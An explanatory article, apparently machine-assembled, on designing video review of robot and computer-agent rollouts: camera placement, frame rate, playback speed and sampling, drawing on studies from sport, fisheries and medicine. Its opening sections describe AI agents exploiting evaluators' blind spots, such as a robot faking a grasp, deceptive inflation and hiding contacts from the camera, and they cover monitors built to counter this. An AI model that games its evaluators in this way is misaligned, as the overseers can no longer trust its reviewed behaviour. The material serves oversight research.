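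An evaluator can also be too suspicious. If CUDA succeeds only 10% of the time, the agent should stop after installing the drivers, which is worth 1. But an evaluator who is 90% sure that a silent log conceals a failure values that run at −4.4. Trying CUDA and logging the likely failure is worth −2.5 on average, and the evaluator values it correctly. Training therefore favors trying CUDA over stopping, which is an example of overjustification.

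Suppose the truly best policy does not look best, and the policy that looks best is not truly best. Lang and colleagues prove that, if each state always produces the same observation, the policy that looks best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to the truly best policy. The theorem concerns the policy that training would reach with unlimited comparisons. It doesn't predict how often real training reaches that policy.

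Both failures can occur in the vase example. If the laboratory trains on runs that reviewers label safe, reviewers will still approve runs in which the arm touches the vase only on the side away from the camera. If reviewers reject every run with a blocked view, the arm may learn to take a slow detour that keeps the gap between it and the vase visible.

One remedy is to tell the learning system what the evaluator could see. In Lang and colleagues' small simulations, a system that knew the evaluator's exact beliefs found the best policy in three of four cases where ordinary training had failed. In the fourth, the evaluator's choices were not enough to determine how much discarding errors mattered. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes a simpler version for cases where the evaluator's only handicap is missing evidence, in which the model that learns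 from the verdicts is given only the evidence the evaluator saw.

*RLHS* (2025) argues that similar misalignment arises whenever evaluators are substantially uncertain, including about what will happen later. That would cover the bottle that falls after the recording stops. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) added a monitor that reads the agent's whole run, a verifier that checks what the monitor flags as deceptive, and a penalty for confirmed deception. They prove that this removes the incentive to deceive if the verifier is perfect and the penalty exceeds what the agent gains from the evaluator's errors. In role-playing tests with small language models, the method mitigated deception 26% better than the strongest alternative. But it depends on a complete record of the run, so the monitor would also miss a contact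 that no instrument recorded.

### How viewpoint changes verdicts

Moving a camera that already has a clear view may matter less than expected. In *That was a foul!*, Vater, Schnyder and Müller (2024) re-created 18 scenes from professional football as animations and showed each from three angles (between the two players, 45° toward the defender and 45° toward the attacker) at distances of 5, 15 and 25 meters. Ten experienced amateur referees judged all 162 clips.

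Neither distance nor angle significantly affected overall accuracy, but distance did matter for play-on scenes, in which play should have continued. At 5 meters, referees judged these scenes about as accurately as fouls, but at 15 and 25 meters they judged them less accurately. The published counts imply that, across all viewpoints, referees called a foul in 81% of foul scenes and 45% of play-on scenes. They recognized only 17% of dives, in which a player pretends to have been fouled, and no angle significantly improved this. Like the 2017 grasp, a dive gives the appearance of contact.

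Every camera in the experiment pointed at the foul, so the result provides little evidence about views that an arm or a body blocks. Ten referees are also too few to rule out moderate effects. The referees were less certain at 25 meters. Their certainty averaged 4.25 out of 6 for correct decisions and 3.85 for incorrect ones, so asking reviewers how sure they are may help pick out clips for a second look, though the difference is small.

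Viewpoint has a clearer effect on judgments of intent. *Body camera footage leads to lower judgments of intent than dash camera* (Turner, Caruso and colleagues, 2019) compared video from a chest-worn camera with video from a dashboard camera or a similar outside position. In two experiments, both cameras recorded actors staging a bump between two people, and viewers rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the bump was intentional. With male actors, ratings averaged 2.66 for the body camera and 3.25 for the outside camera; with female actors, they averaged 2.79 and 3.58.

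Nobody could say which of those ratings was right. A later experiment used plainly deliberate acts, such as tipping over a cup or kicking over a trash can. Viewers' average rating of intent was 6.40 for video from an outside view, 4.97 for body-camera video that showed nothing of the wearer, and 6.46 for body-camera video that showed the wearer's arms or feet. In another experiment, adding the wearer's name and photograph to the body-camera video made almost no difference. Across all 26 videos in the study, Courthouse News reported, the share of time the actor was on screen predicted judged intent, while the number and length of appearances did not.

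These judgments can affect decisions. In the final experiment, participants eligible for jury duty read a police report and watched one of two videos of the same incident. Of those who saw the body-camera video, 49% would have indicted the officer for assault, compared with 71% of those who saw the dashboard video.

A robot's wrist camera often shows little of the arm, much as a body camera shows little of its wearer. If the effect of body-camera footage on blame carries over to robots, reviewers using the wrist view may be slower to blame the arm for a fallen cup. They should judge cause from a fixed camera. They should also be asked whether the arm knocked the cup over, because asking whether it was "careless" or "deliberate" invites them to judge intent.

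### What a second camera adds

A second camera helps most when it shows something the first cannot. *LessMimic* (2026) gives an extreme example from robot control. A humanoid robot learning to sit on a chair never succeeded with only a forward-facing camera, which had a poor view of the contact behind the robot. Adding a rear view raised its average success rate to 31%.

*Recovering the View* (2026) measures the benefit of moving a camera when something blocks a robot's view. For each such moment, it compares how much of the target the moved camera sees with how much it would have seen from its original position. A laboratory could compare two fixed positions in the same way, using the moments when the robot's arm blocks the main view.

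In the vase example, six of the 20 violations were contacts hidden from the camera, so a reviewer who catches 96% of visible violations would find about 13. If an overhead camera shows five of those six contacts, the same reviewer would find about 18. Watching two pictures at once may lower the 96% rate, but the reviewer would still find more violations with the second camera unless the rate falls below about 71%.

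A reviewer watching two recordings side by side may miss a 40-millisecond touch in one while looking at the other. People who supervised a computer agent in Tang, Chen and colleagues' experiment reported a similar problem when they switched between its written plan and its screen. Watching the recordings one after the other avoids this problem but doubles the review time for 1,000 one-minute rollouts from about 17 hours to 33. The second recording adds little if both cameras show the same side of the vase.

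Using each view for a different purpose is a reasonable compromise. *RoboWorld* (2026) instructs an AI judge to decide from two fixed views whether the robot handled the object, and to use the wrist view only to spot errors in the generated video. A human reviewer could watch one main view throughout and open a second only where the arm blocks the first, so the extra viewing time would equal the time the main view is blocked.

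The table below sorts the two vase rules and five others that the laboratory might add.

| Rule for the robot arm | Visible sign of a breach | Required view | Required sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not touch the vase | Vase rocks or slides; a light touch may show nothing | Side view of the contact point, plus a second angle when the arm blocks it | Force or contact sensor for light touches |
| Stay at least 5 cm from the vase | Gap narrower than a 5 cm mark | Overhead for horizontal gaps, side for vertical ones | Depth camera or position log for close cases |
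| Keep force below a set limit | Bending or movement, often nothing | Close view of the object | Force sensor |
| Do not touch surfaces above a set temperature | None until steam, smoke or melting | Thermal image | Thermal camera or temperature probe |
| Keep below a set speed near the vase | Large movement between frames | Across the direction of travel, with distance marks | Joint log |
| Stay out of the marked zone | Arm crosses the line | Overhead, plus side if the zone has a height limit | None if the whole boundary is visible |
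| Leave every object stable | Object leans, rolls or falls | Fixed view that continues after the task | Tilt sensor or later photograph for slow failures |

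## Choosing a frame rate for brief events

A camera with a clear view of the vase can still miss the robot touching it, because video is a series of still images with gaps between them. The *frame rate*, the number of images a camera records per second, determines how long those gaps are. A laboratory has to choose the rate before the robot runs, because editing cannot recover what happened between two frames.

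### How often a brief event falls on a frame

Suppose a camera takes a picture every T seconds, and a contact that lasts d seconds begins at a random moment. The wait until the next picture is equally likely to be anything from 0 to T. The contact appears in a picture only if that wait is shorter than d, so

chance that at least one frame shows the event = min(1, d/T)

The average number of frames that show the event is d/T, which can exceed 1. The table gives this average for a 40-millisecond contact. Its last column shows how far a robot hand moving at 0.5 meters per second travels between frames.

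| Frames per second | Interval | Chance that a frame shows the contact | Frames that show it | Movement between frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 ms | 4% | 0 or 1 | 50 cm |
| 5 | 200 ms | 20% | 0 or 1 | 10 cm |
| 15 | 67 ms | 60% | 0 or 1 | 3.3 cm |
| 30 | 33 ms | 100% | 1 or 2 | 1.7 cm |
| 50 | 20 ms | 100% | 2 | 1 cm |
| 100 | 10 ms | 100% | 4 | 0.5 cm |
| 240 | 4 ms | 100% | 9 or 10 | 0.2 cm |

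Repeated contacts only slowly raise the chance that a frame shows one. If the arm taps the vase five times at unrelated moments, a camera that records one frame per second has only an 18% chance of showing any of them.

The frame rate needed depends on how long the evidence of an event stays visible, which may be longer than the contact itself. If an agent touches a vase and sets it rocking for half a second, a camera recording two frames per second will always capture at least one frame of the rocking vase, though a single frame of a slightly tilted vase may not convince reviewers. If the touch leaves no visible trace, a frame must capture the contact itself.

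### Movement between frames and during them

The position of a moving object is uncertain between frames by

movement between frames = speed × frame interval

Whether a low frame rate hides a breach of the 5 cm rule depends on the hand's path. If the hand passes the vase in a straight line, one frame is always captured within half a frame interval of its closest approach. At 30 frames per second, the hand is then at most 0.8 cm from that point, which barely changes its distance from the vase. At 5 frames per second, it may be 5 cm from that point. A hand that came within 3 cm of the vase can then appear 5.8 cm away in the nearest frame, so the reviewer would see no frame that breaks the rule.

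If the hand heads straight for the vase and then reverses, its closest approach is harder to judge, because all of its movement between the last frame and the reversal brings it closer to the vase. Even at 30 frames per second, a hand that comes within 4.5 cm can appear to get no closer than 5.3 cm. Reviewers can estimate the missing part of a smooth pass by following the path from frame to frame, but they cannot tell where between two frames a sudden reversal took place.

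Each frame also takes time to record. During this time, the *exposure*, the camera collects light, and anything that moves leaves a smear:

blur = speed × exposure time

With an exposure of 1/60 of a second, a hand moving at 0.5 meters per second smears across 8 mm. The camera described earlier, in which a pixel covers about 1 mm, would spread the hand's edge over roughly nine pixels. An exposure of 1/1,000 of a second cuts the smear to half a millimeter but admits about 6% as much light, so the laboratory needs brighter lamps or must accept a grainier picture. Raising the frame rate without shortening the exposure does not reduce the blur.

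A long exposure makes a frame more likely to record part of a brief contact. At 15 frames per second, a 1/60-second exposure overlaps a 40-millisecond contact 85% of the time, up from 60% for an instantaneous picture. But in more than half of those cases, the frame mixes the contact with the movement just before or after it, and the reviewer sees a blur and can't tell whether it reaches the vase.

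### What race-walking judges could see

Reviewers can miss an event even when it appears on several frames. The closest test of how well people see violations of a physical constraint comes from race walking. Its rules forbid any loss of contact with the ground that is visible to the human eye, and require the advancing leg to be straight from the moment it lands until the body passes over it.

For *Assessment of IAAF Racewalk Judges' Ability to Detect Legal and Non-legal Technique*, Hanley, Tucker and Bissas (2019) filmed 20 race walkers, half of whom had competed at the 2016 Olympics or the 2017 World Championships. The walkers crossed three force plates that took 1,000 readings per second. The researchers used these readings to calculate each *flight time*, the period when neither foot touched the ground. One camera followed the walkers at 50 frames per second to make the clips for judging,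 and the researchers used footage from a second camera, at 100 frames per second, to measure knee angles. The judging clips were shot with an exposure of 1/1,750 of a second, which required 26 overhead lights drawing about 104 kilowatts.

Eighty-five people judged the clips online. Thirteen held the top international grade, Level III, and 17 held Level II. Another 33 had a Level I or national qualification, and 22 had none. Each clip repeated until the viewer answered, but viewers couldn't pause it or slow it down.

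| Flight time | Frames per flight at 50 per second | Viewers who reported loss of contact |
|---|---|---|
| Under 33 ms | 0 to 2 | Fewer than 12.5% |
| 40 to 45 ms | 2 or 3 | Usually no more than 37.5% (three in eight) |
| 60 ms or more | At least 3 | More than 85% |

The researchers fitted a curve to all 20 walkers, and it gives a detection rate of 21% for a flight of 40 milliseconds, which is as long as the briefest contacts with the vase. The curve is only a rough guide, since it accounts for three-quarters of the variation between walkers. Still, the recording contained two sharp frames of every such flight, and about four in five viewers did not report it.

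Those viewers also had many chances to see a flight. Walkers at racing pace take more than three steps per second, and the reported viewing times suggest that each clip lasted at least ten seconds, so each showing probably contained over 30 flights. Most people watched at least twice. If a robot touches a vase once, the reviewer has only one 40-millisecond chance per viewing to see it.

These percentages may not carry over to robots. The judges' rule covers only visible loss of contact, so a judge who passed a 30-millisecond flight made no mistake under that rule. Every walker had some flight, so the study has no flightless clips from which to calculate a false alarm rate. Viewers seldom reported the shortest flights, so some may have been reluctant to report flight at all, and a judge more willing to do so might have reported more of both the 40-millisecond flights and the very short ones.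 The viewers watched on YouTube, and some of their screens may have shown fewer than 50 frames per second. In a real race, other walkers block the view, and judges know that an objection may help to disqualify someone.

Judges' qualifications made little difference to flight detection overall, but they seemed to help with one walker whose flights lasted about 55 milliseconds. Nearly half of the Level III judges and 60% of the Level II judges reported loss of contact for that walker, compared with 18% to 32% in the less qualified groups. With only one walker, the gap suggests at most that training helps near the limit of what people can see.

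Training mattered much more for judging bent knees. With two unusual walkers excluded, the correlation between each group's reports and the actual knee angle at landing was 0.79 for Level III judges, 0.67 for Level II, 0.62 for Level I and 0.17 for people without qualifications. The unqualified viewers were almost as likely to object to a straight leg as to a bent one. Hanley and colleagues conclude that people can learn to judge knees, but that very short flights are beyond the human visual system whatever the judge's grade. Training is therefore unlikely to enable reviewers to catch 30-millisecond touches at normal speed.

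One of the two unusual walkers had bent knees and the longest flights in the study, at 68 milliseconds. Every Level III judge reported the loss of contact, but relatively few viewers reported the knees. The researchers think the flight was so obvious that judges didn't concern themselves with anything else. Someone reviewing robot video may likewise stop looking after finding one violation, so a form that asks for a separate verdict on each rule is safer than one that asks only whether the run was safe.

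Supervisors could also use viewing time to choose which clips need a second look. Viewers took longest, nearly 40 seconds, over flights of about 46 milliseconds, and decided faster when flights were much shorter or much longer. A laboratory could log how often reviewers replay each clip and recheck the most replayed ones, but this would miss the briefest contacts because people pass those quickly.

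The walkers may have adapted to what judges can see. Flights lasted 30 to 50 milliseconds in 65% of the athletes, and flight time increased with speed. Judges disqualify athletes for longer flights but don't punish shorter ones, so athletes have good reason to walk as fast as they can without the flight becoming visible. The robot that learned to fake a grasp adapted in a similar way to what its evaluators could see.

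Earlier evidence supports this but is more limited. *Detection of Illegal Race Walking* (Lee, Mellifont and colleagues, 2013) describes a previous test in which judges caught no flights under 50 milliseconds and 57% of longer ones. Lee and colleagues take 60 milliseconds as the shortest action the eye can process accurately. The later results fit a gradual decline in detection as flights get shorter better than a fixed limit, since a minority of viewers reported flights of 40 to 45 milliseconds.

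### Choosing the moment of a kick

Some rules require a reviewer to say exactly when something happened. Football's offside rule, the best-studied case, depends on where the players were when a teammate played the ball. When English football introduced video review in 2019, an operator picked that moment from broadcast footage. According to the Premier League's *How offsides are determined by VAR*, the footage ran at 50 frames per second, and the operator had to choose one of those frames as the point of contact.

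This method has a built-in error, as Mather (2020) explains in *A step to VAR*. In one frame the foot is approaching the ball, and in the next it is touching it. The operator chooses the second frame, but contact could have begun at any time in the 20 milliseconds before it, and on average began 10 milliseconds earlier. The players have kept moving in the meantime:

average position error = speed × frame interval ÷ 2

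An attacker running at 20 km/h moves 5.6 cm in 10 milliseconds, and up to 11 cm in the full interval between frames. Because the chosen frame is never early, the attacker always appears too far forward. Reviewing more incidents the same way does not cancel this error. If the defender runs in the opposite direction at the same speed, the error in the gap between them doubles.

Blur adds to this. Mather estimates that one pixel covers about 2.5 cm of the pitch and that moving players blur across roughly eight pixels, which leaves their position uncertain by perhaps 10 cm either way. Mather proposed drawing a "zone of uncertainty" on the pitch instead of a one-pixel line. From the 2021/22 season, the Premier League added thicker lines for marginal cases and treated overlapping lines as onside, which gives the attacker the benefit of the doubt. In a safety review, doubtful cases should instead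 count as possible violations, so a gap that might be under 5 cm would get a second check.

People may judge that a kick happened later than it did, by much more than the frame rate can explain. In Soltani (2022), *Is perception of VAR outcome biomechanically accurate?*, ten college students watched staged passes from several camera angles, chose the moment of the kick and judged whether the receiver was offside. On average, they chose a moment 132 milliseconds later than the one recorded by a motion-capture system, which tracked markers on the players and the ball. Soltani calculated in The Conversation that a player running at 8 meters per second covers about a meter in that time.

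The University of Bath's *Motion capture reveals why VAR in football struggles with offside decisions* quotes Soltani's explanation that blur and low frame rates force viewers to extrapolate. That can explain only part of the 132-millisecond error, which spans about four frames even at 30 frames per second, while choosing the first frame after contact adds at most one frame of error. The students were not trained replay operators, and ten people are too few to give a precise figure. Still, a laboratory that needs the time of a contact could ask reviewers for the last frame that clearly shows no contact and the first that clearly shows it, which would probably be better than asking for a single moment. The interval between the two frames would also show the remaining uncertainty.

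FIFA eventually stopped relying on cameras to time the kick in offside decisions. Sports Video Group's *FIFA World Cup 2022* (2022) reports that detecting the kick automatically was one of the main challenges in developing the new system, and that human operators tended to pick different body parts when drawing offside lines. The system described in FIFA's *Semi-automated offside technology* addressed both problems with twelve cameras under the stadium roof, which tracked 29 points on each player's body 50 times per second, and a motion sensor inside the ball, which sent data 500 times per second. A player running at 20 km/h moves only about 1 cm in the 2 milliseconds between sensor readings.

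A runner's position changes smoothly, so software can interpolate it between camera frames, but a kick is abrupt and needs the faster instrument. The same approach would work for the vase, with a camera following the arm and a small motion sensor on the vase timing any touch, provided that both use the same clock.

Officials still check the result. At the 2022 World Cup, they confirmed the kick point and the offside line before the referee announced a decision. For the 2026 tournament, the system now sends clear offsides straight to the officials on the pitch, as FIFA's *Faster offside decisions, more stable referee body cams* (2026) describes. The ball again carried a sensor recording 500 times per second, according to Ingenia's *Football by numbers*.

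The Premier League took a different approach in April 2025. Its *Semi-automated offside technology* describes up to 30 cameras per stadium, several recording 100 frames per second, and no sensor in the ball. If the kick point comes from the faster cameras, the average timing error falls from 10 to 5 milliseconds, and the average error in the attacker's position falls from 5.6 to 2.8 cm. The league says the system makes decisions faster but not more accurate, because offside calls that season had already been "adjudged to be 100 per cent correct". If the people who assessed those calls also relied on video at 50 frames per second, they would have repeated the timing error and found nothing wrong.

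### Screenshots as samples

The screenshots in a computer agent's rollout are usually much further apart in time than video frames. Reviewing them resembles *momentary time sampling*, a method from behavioral coding, in which trained observers record what people or animals do. The observer divides a session into intervals and notes only what is happening at the end of each. Researchers have measured this method's errors by simulating behavior with known timing.

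*Simulation Theory Applied to Direct Systematic Observation* (Manolov and Losada, 2017) simulated events and gaps of random length, then sampled them in three ways.

| Method | What the observer records | Error in the estimated share of time | Counterpart in agent review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentary time sampling | What is happening at the end of the interval | None on average | One screenshot per step |
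| Partial-interval recording | Anything that happens at any point in the interval | Too high | A log of every window or message that appeared during the step |
| Whole-interval recording | Only what lasts for the whole interval | Too low | An alarm that ignores anything shorter than the step |

Manolov and Losada found that momentary sampling undercounts events when the interval between samples is longer than the average event and overcounts them when the interval is shorter. The frame formula predicts this, because an event of length d appears in d/T samples on average, where T is the interval. If a warning stays on screen for one second and screenshots are five seconds apart, a reviewer will see about one warning in five.

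A sampling method that is accurate on average can still give poor individual estimates. Brereton, Tuke and Fernandez (2022), in *A simulated comparison of behavioural observation sampling methods*, simulated a behavior that took up 0.3% of the time and sampled it every 500 seconds. Momentary sampling was off by only 0.2 percentage points on average, but most individual estimates were between 0.3 points too low, where no sample showed the behavior, and 12 points too high. Partial-interval recording at the same spacing overestimated the behavior by about 90 points.

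Momentary sampling is the better choice for estimating what share of a month an agent spent on unrelated websites. A safety reviewer, however, judges one rollout at a time and needs to know whether something happened even once. Partial-interval recording suits that purpose despite its exaggeration, because it includes everything that occurred, however briefly. Brereton and colleagues generally prefer momentary sampling, but suggest that partial-interval recording may remain the most useful method for important behaviors that are rare and short.

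Studies of real animals show the same losses. *A methodological approach to compare continuous and instantaneous sampling*, a study of dairy cows and their newborn calves, compared a continuous record with samples taken at intervals from 30 seconds to 10 minutes. Restlessness appeared only in the continuous record. Nursing appeared in the samples taken every 30 seconds but not in those taken at longer intervals.

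*Comparing behavioural sampling methods in shelter dogs* reports that sampling every 15 to 60 seconds underestimated the time dogs spent on behaviors such as drinking, lip licking and sniffing by 63% to 95%. This conflicts with the simulations, which showed no average error. Time spent lying still was underestimated just as severely, even though lying still should last long enough to appear in the samples, so the way the study converted samples into durations may be partly responsible.

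These simulations sample at times unrelated to the behavior, but an agent's software usually takes a screenshot at a set point after each action. Suppose the "Sending" message from the earlier email example appears as soon as the agent clicks and disappears a second later. If the software always waits two seconds, the message will never appear in a screenshot, however many emails the agent sends. If it waits half a second, the message will appear every time. The d/T formula applies only if the timing is random, so developers should find out when their software takes screenshots.

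Automatic judges often sample video sparsely too. The judge in *RoboWorld* scores 30-second robot runs from one frame per second, in two groups of 15 frames. A 40-millisecond contact would appear in its input 4% of the time, and half a second of rocking would appear half the time. The sampling seems adequate for the judge's job of scoring task progress. An object that reaches the right place generally stays there for many frames, and the judge's scores for eight robot policies correlated at 0.989 with a leaderboard from real robots.

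Reusing that setup to judge safety would require more than a higher frame rate. The system keeps the better of the two groups' scores and skips the second group if the robot has already succeeded in the first. Both choices suit measuring success, but a safety judge would have to keep the worse score and watch to the end.

### Setting the rate

The laboratory can choose a frame rate based on the shortest event its rules cover. To record at least n frames of an event that lasts d seconds, a camera needs n/d frames per second. Recording one frame of a 40-millisecond contact requires 25 frames per second, and recording three requires 75. Three is a sensible minimum, because a single frame of the arm touching the vase looks much like one of the arm passing just in front of it.

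Extra frames become useful when a reviewer slows the video or steps through it. At normal speed, a 40-millisecond contact lasts 40 milliseconds whether the camera recorded two frames of it or ten, and the race-walking results suggest that most viewers would miss it either way.

For the clearance rule, the required frame rate is the arm's speed divided by the movement the laboratory can tolerate between frames. For an arm moving at 0.5 meters per second and a tolerance of half a centimeter, the required rate is 100 frames per second.

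At 240 frames per second, 1,000 one-minute rollouts produce 14.4 million frames per camera, compared with 1.8 million at 30. The laboratory could keep the fast footage only for moments when the arm is within 20 cm of the vase, according to the robot's position log, and store the rest at 30. For a computer agent, a continuous recording at 10 frames per second would capture a one-second message in about ten frames. Events too quick for that, such as a script opening and closing a file in a few milliseconds, should be recorded in a log instead.

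Reviewers may see fewer frames per second than the camera is rated for, because recorders can drop frames when overloaded and video software may discard more during compression. A simple check is to place a small light in view, have it flash for 40 milliseconds at random moments, and count the flashes in the file that reviewers will watch. If any flashes are missing at a nominal 50 frames per second, brief contacts can go missing in the same way.

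## Choosing the playback speed

The *playback speed*, how fast a recording runs relative to real time, largely determines how long a review takes. A one-minute rollout takes 15 seconds to watch at four times real speed and four minutes at a quarter of real speed. Playback speed also affects which violations reviewers see and how serious those violations look.

An event that lasts d seconds stays on screen for d/s seconds at playback speed s. Fast playback also drops frames. At 4×, a monitor that redraws its picture 60 times per second can show only 15 pictures for each second of the rollout, even if the camera recorded 100. A brief event can then fall between pictures, just as it can with a slow camera:

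chance that the screen shows the event = min(1, 60 × d/s)

The table applies this to a 40-millisecond contact that the camera filmed at 30 frames per second or more.

| Playback speed | Time the contact is on screen | Chance that the screen shows it | Time to watch 1,000 one-minute rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¼× | 160 ms | 100% | 67 hours |
| 1× | 40 ms | 100% | 17 hours |
| 2× | 20 ms | 100% | 8 hours |
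| 4× | 10 ms | 60% | 4 hours |
| 8× | 5 ms | 30% | 2 hours |
| 16× | 2.5 ms | 15% | 1 hour |

Above 2.4×, some of these contacts never appear on screen. Reviewers may still miss them at lower speeds, since viewers in the race-walking study reported only about a fifth of 40-millisecond flights at normal speed.

### Counting fish at up to 16 times real speed

Some Hawaiʻi fishing boats use longlines, which carry more than 2,000 baited hooks and take about 12 hours to haul in. Stahl and Carnes (2020), in *Detection Accuracy in the Hawaiʻi Longline Electronic Monitoring Program*, asked three reviewers to watch footage of these hauls and count every fish or other animal that came up. All three had done the same job at sea. They scanned at 4, 8 or 16 times real speed and slowed or paused the video to identify what they spotted. At 16×, a hook came up about once per second. Above that speed the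 video skipped, and some catches never appeared on screen.

The reviewers completed 240 reviews of hauls, including 30 hauls that all three watched at 8×. Stahl and Carnes compared their counts with those of an observer who had been on board. These percentages come from adding up the published counts:

| Playback speed | Kept fish counted, as a share of the observers' count | Discards counted, as a share of the observers' count | Lowest and highest reviewer, discards |
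|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 103% | 79% | 60% and 96% |
| 8× | 102% | 82% | 72% and 92% |
| 16× | 101% | 69% | 39% and 83% |

The paper divides the observers' discard count by each reviewer's count and averages this ratio over hauls. At 8× speed, the average ratios for the three reviewers were 1.10, 1.25 and 1.51. At 16×, they ranged from 1.27 to 3.20.

Kept fish are mostly large, and the crew handles them on deck long enough for a reviewer to see them at any of these speeds. Discarded fish often never come aboard. A crew member may shake a small fish off the hook or cut the line on a shark, and the only visible sign may be a change in how that person's hands move. A touch on the vase is more like a discard, since it can be just as brief and easy to miss.

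Matching totals don't prove that reviewers and observers counted the same fish, and the observers made mistakes too. On one trip, all three reviewers found at least 20 more tuna than the observer had.

Stahl and Carnes chose trips on which observers had recorded protected animals, but didn't tell the reviewers. At 4×, one reviewer missed a leatherback turtle that another found at 16×. Another 4× review missed a Risso's dolphin, which the project manager later found in the footage. At 16×, a reviewer missed a black-footed albatross that someone else had found at 4×; the bird was on camera only briefly. Three other albatrosses never appeared on camera, so reviewers couldn't have found them at any speed. Reviewers also missed five of seven oceanic whitetip sharks, and Stahl and Carnes could not determine why.

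Excluding the sharks and the animals that were never on camera, reviewers found 18 of 20 protected animals at 4× and 17 of 18 at 16×. At 8× there were only two such animals, and all three reviewers found both. These samples are too small to rank the speeds.

The reviewers missed the turtle and the dolphin because they had skipped those parts of the video, not because of the 4× playback. Sensor readings showed that the reel had stopped and the boat had slowed, which usually means the crew is untangling gear, but in both cases the crew had stopped to deal with the animal. In the dolphin's case, the reviewer had already found a shark on a nearby hook and probably thought it explained the stop.

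A robot arm may also stop because it has hit something, so a pause is a bad place to skip. The instructions in Hawaiʻi prohibited skipping, but two reviewers skipped anyway, perhaps because progress at 4× was slow. A laboratory could set its video player to record which seconds each reviewer watched and at what speed.

The study can't establish the best speed. Different reviewers were supposed to watch the same 89 hauls at 4× and 16×, and the shared 8× hauls would show how much the reviewers differed. The contractor delivered an incomplete set of reviews, so the final comparison mixes differences between speeds with differences between boats and reviewers. Stahl and Carnes suspect that speed mattered less than the boat or the reviewer. NOAA Fisheries, the US agency responsible for these fisheries, nevertheless described 8× as optimal, 4× as too slow to hold reviewers' attention and 16× as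 too fast to catch everything. The low discard counts at 16× support the claim that it is too fast, but there is little evidence that 8× is better than 4×.

### Searching capsule video for a few abnormal frames

In capsule endoscopy, a patient swallows a small camera, and a doctor searches the video of the bowel for signs of disease. Almost every frame is normal, as in a batch of mostly safe rollouts. *Detection of lesions during capsule endoscopy* (Zheng, Hawkins and colleagues, 2012) tested 17 readers on 24 clips in four viewing modes. Readers found 43% to 47% of lesions in three of the modes and 26% in the fastest single-image mode, which showed 25 images per second. More experienced readers did no better than less experienced ones.

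How long each image stayed on screen may explain the drop. Single images last 40 milliseconds each at 25 per second and 67 milliseconds at 15 per second. The other two modes showed four consecutive images together, at 20 or 30 images per second in total, so each image stayed up for 200 or 133 milliseconds. The reader had to search four images at once, but detection was about as good as with single images at 15 per second. Reviewers of a computer agent's screenshots could try the same layout if the text is still legible with four screenshots on one monitor.

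A later experiment, *A critical analysis of the effect of view mode and frame rate* (Nakamura et al., 2015), measured how smaller increases in speed affect detection. Six readers, three of them novices, watched one clip containing 60 images of abnormal blood vessels and pressed a counter whenever they saw one. Raising the rate from 10 to 15 images per second cut reading time by a third, but readers counted 25% to 28% fewer abnormal images. A reader who misses one image may still catch the lesion, since it may appear in several. However, ordinary readers may miss more images than these readers did, because they don't know exactly what to look for.

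According to *Small-Bowel Capsule Endoscopy*, a 2021 review, the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy recommends reading at most 10 images per second in single view and accepts up to 20 with several images on screen. The *First Brazilian expert consensus for video capsule endoscopy and balloon-assisted enteroscopy* supports the same limits and describes the loss from faster reading as small but measurable. Both advise reading even more slowly in the first part of the small bowel. A laboratory could similarly play the video slowly only where the arm is near the vase.

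Software can also save time by leaving images out. In *New Generation Express View*, a study of 126 patients, such software cut the median reading time from 71 minutes to 13. Compared with a standard reading, the shortened reading identified 86% of the patients with significant findings. That figure rose to 97% after the researchers reviewed the discrepancies and reclassified the findings. A developer who shortens rollout videos should likewise have someone watch a sample of them in full to find out what the software removes.

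### What slow motion makes clearer

Slow motion gives reviewers more time with each frame, which seems to help most when a scene is crowded. In *Does slow motion impact on the perception of foul play in football?* (Spitz, Put and colleagues, 2017), football referees watched scenes with and without fouls and made the correct decision about the foul in 67% of cases in slow motion and 56% in real time. According to a statement from the researchers' university, *Slow motion makes football referees more likely to give a red card* (2017), the improvement occurred only at corner kicks, where many players push and jump at once. Video of a robot reaching into a full dish rack is similar, because several objects may move at once.

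In *The impact of video speed on the decision-making process of sports officials*, Spitz, Moors and colleagues (2018) tested how playback speed affects which card referees give for a tackle. They showed 88 elite referees 60 tackles from international matches, half in real time and half at a quarter of that speed. The referees watched each clip once and then chose no card, a yellow card or a red card. Two former international referees had set the reference decisions and settled their disagreements with the chief refereeing officer of UEFA, European football's governing body.

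The referees matched the reference decision 61% of the time in real time and 63% in slow motion, a difference that could be due to chance. Accuracy is a weak measure here because 36 of the 60 reference decisions were yellow cards, so a referee who showed a yellow card for every tackle would have scored 60%.

Slow motion multiplied the odds of a harsher decision by about 2.5. According to the university's statement, 10% of referees gave a red card in real time for tackles that deserved a yellow card, and 20% did so in slow motion. In signal detection terms, slow motion seems to have changed the referees' criterion with little change in their sensitivity. If a laboratory asked reviewers to watch everything in slow motion and rate how dangerous it looked, their ratings might be more severe but no more accurate.

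The experts who set the reference decisions could watch the clips at both speeds, so slow motion may have influenced their decisions as well.

### The dispute over judged intent

Slow motion may make an action look more serious by making it seem more deliberate. *Slow Motion Increases Perceived Intent* (Caruso, Burns and Converse, 2016) reports four experiments with 1,610 people, using surveillance footage of a murder and broadcast replays of violent tackles in American football. People who watched in slow motion judged the actions more intentional, partly because they felt that the person had had more time to act. According to Chicago Booth's *Slow-Motion Video Makes Juries More Likely to Convict*, this happened even when viewers knew how much time had actually passed.

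The researchers also combined participants' verdicts into 1,000 simulated juries at each speed. At regular speed, 39 juries voted unanimously to convict, compared with 150 in slow motion. That fourfold difference is large enough to matter to a defendant, but it exaggerates the effect on each person. If 12 jurors vote independently, a rise from about 76% to 85% in each juror's chance of voting to convict is enough to produce it.

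Watching the video at both speeds reduced the bias but did not remove it. Medical Xpress (2016) reported that viewers of both versions were still just under twice as likely to vote to convict for first-degree murder.

In *Is the perception of intent by association football officials influenced by video playback speed?*, Mather and Breivik (2020) dispute that slow motion makes experts see more intent. Eighty elite English officials judged 60 incidents after watching two clips of each. They called 53.8% of the incidents deliberate when both clips were in slow motion, compared with 56.3% when both were in real time. In slow motion, they judged yellow-card incidents less severely and red-card incidents more severely, which made the two kinds easier to tell apart. Their agreement with a panel of senior referees was nearly the same in slow motion (55.4%) and real time (55.0%).

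The two groups used different clips, which may explain part of the conflict. Spitz and colleagues slowed each entire clip, so it took four times as long to watch. Mather and Breivik kept every clip to six seconds, so their slow-motion clips showed only the moments around the contact and left out much of the build-up.

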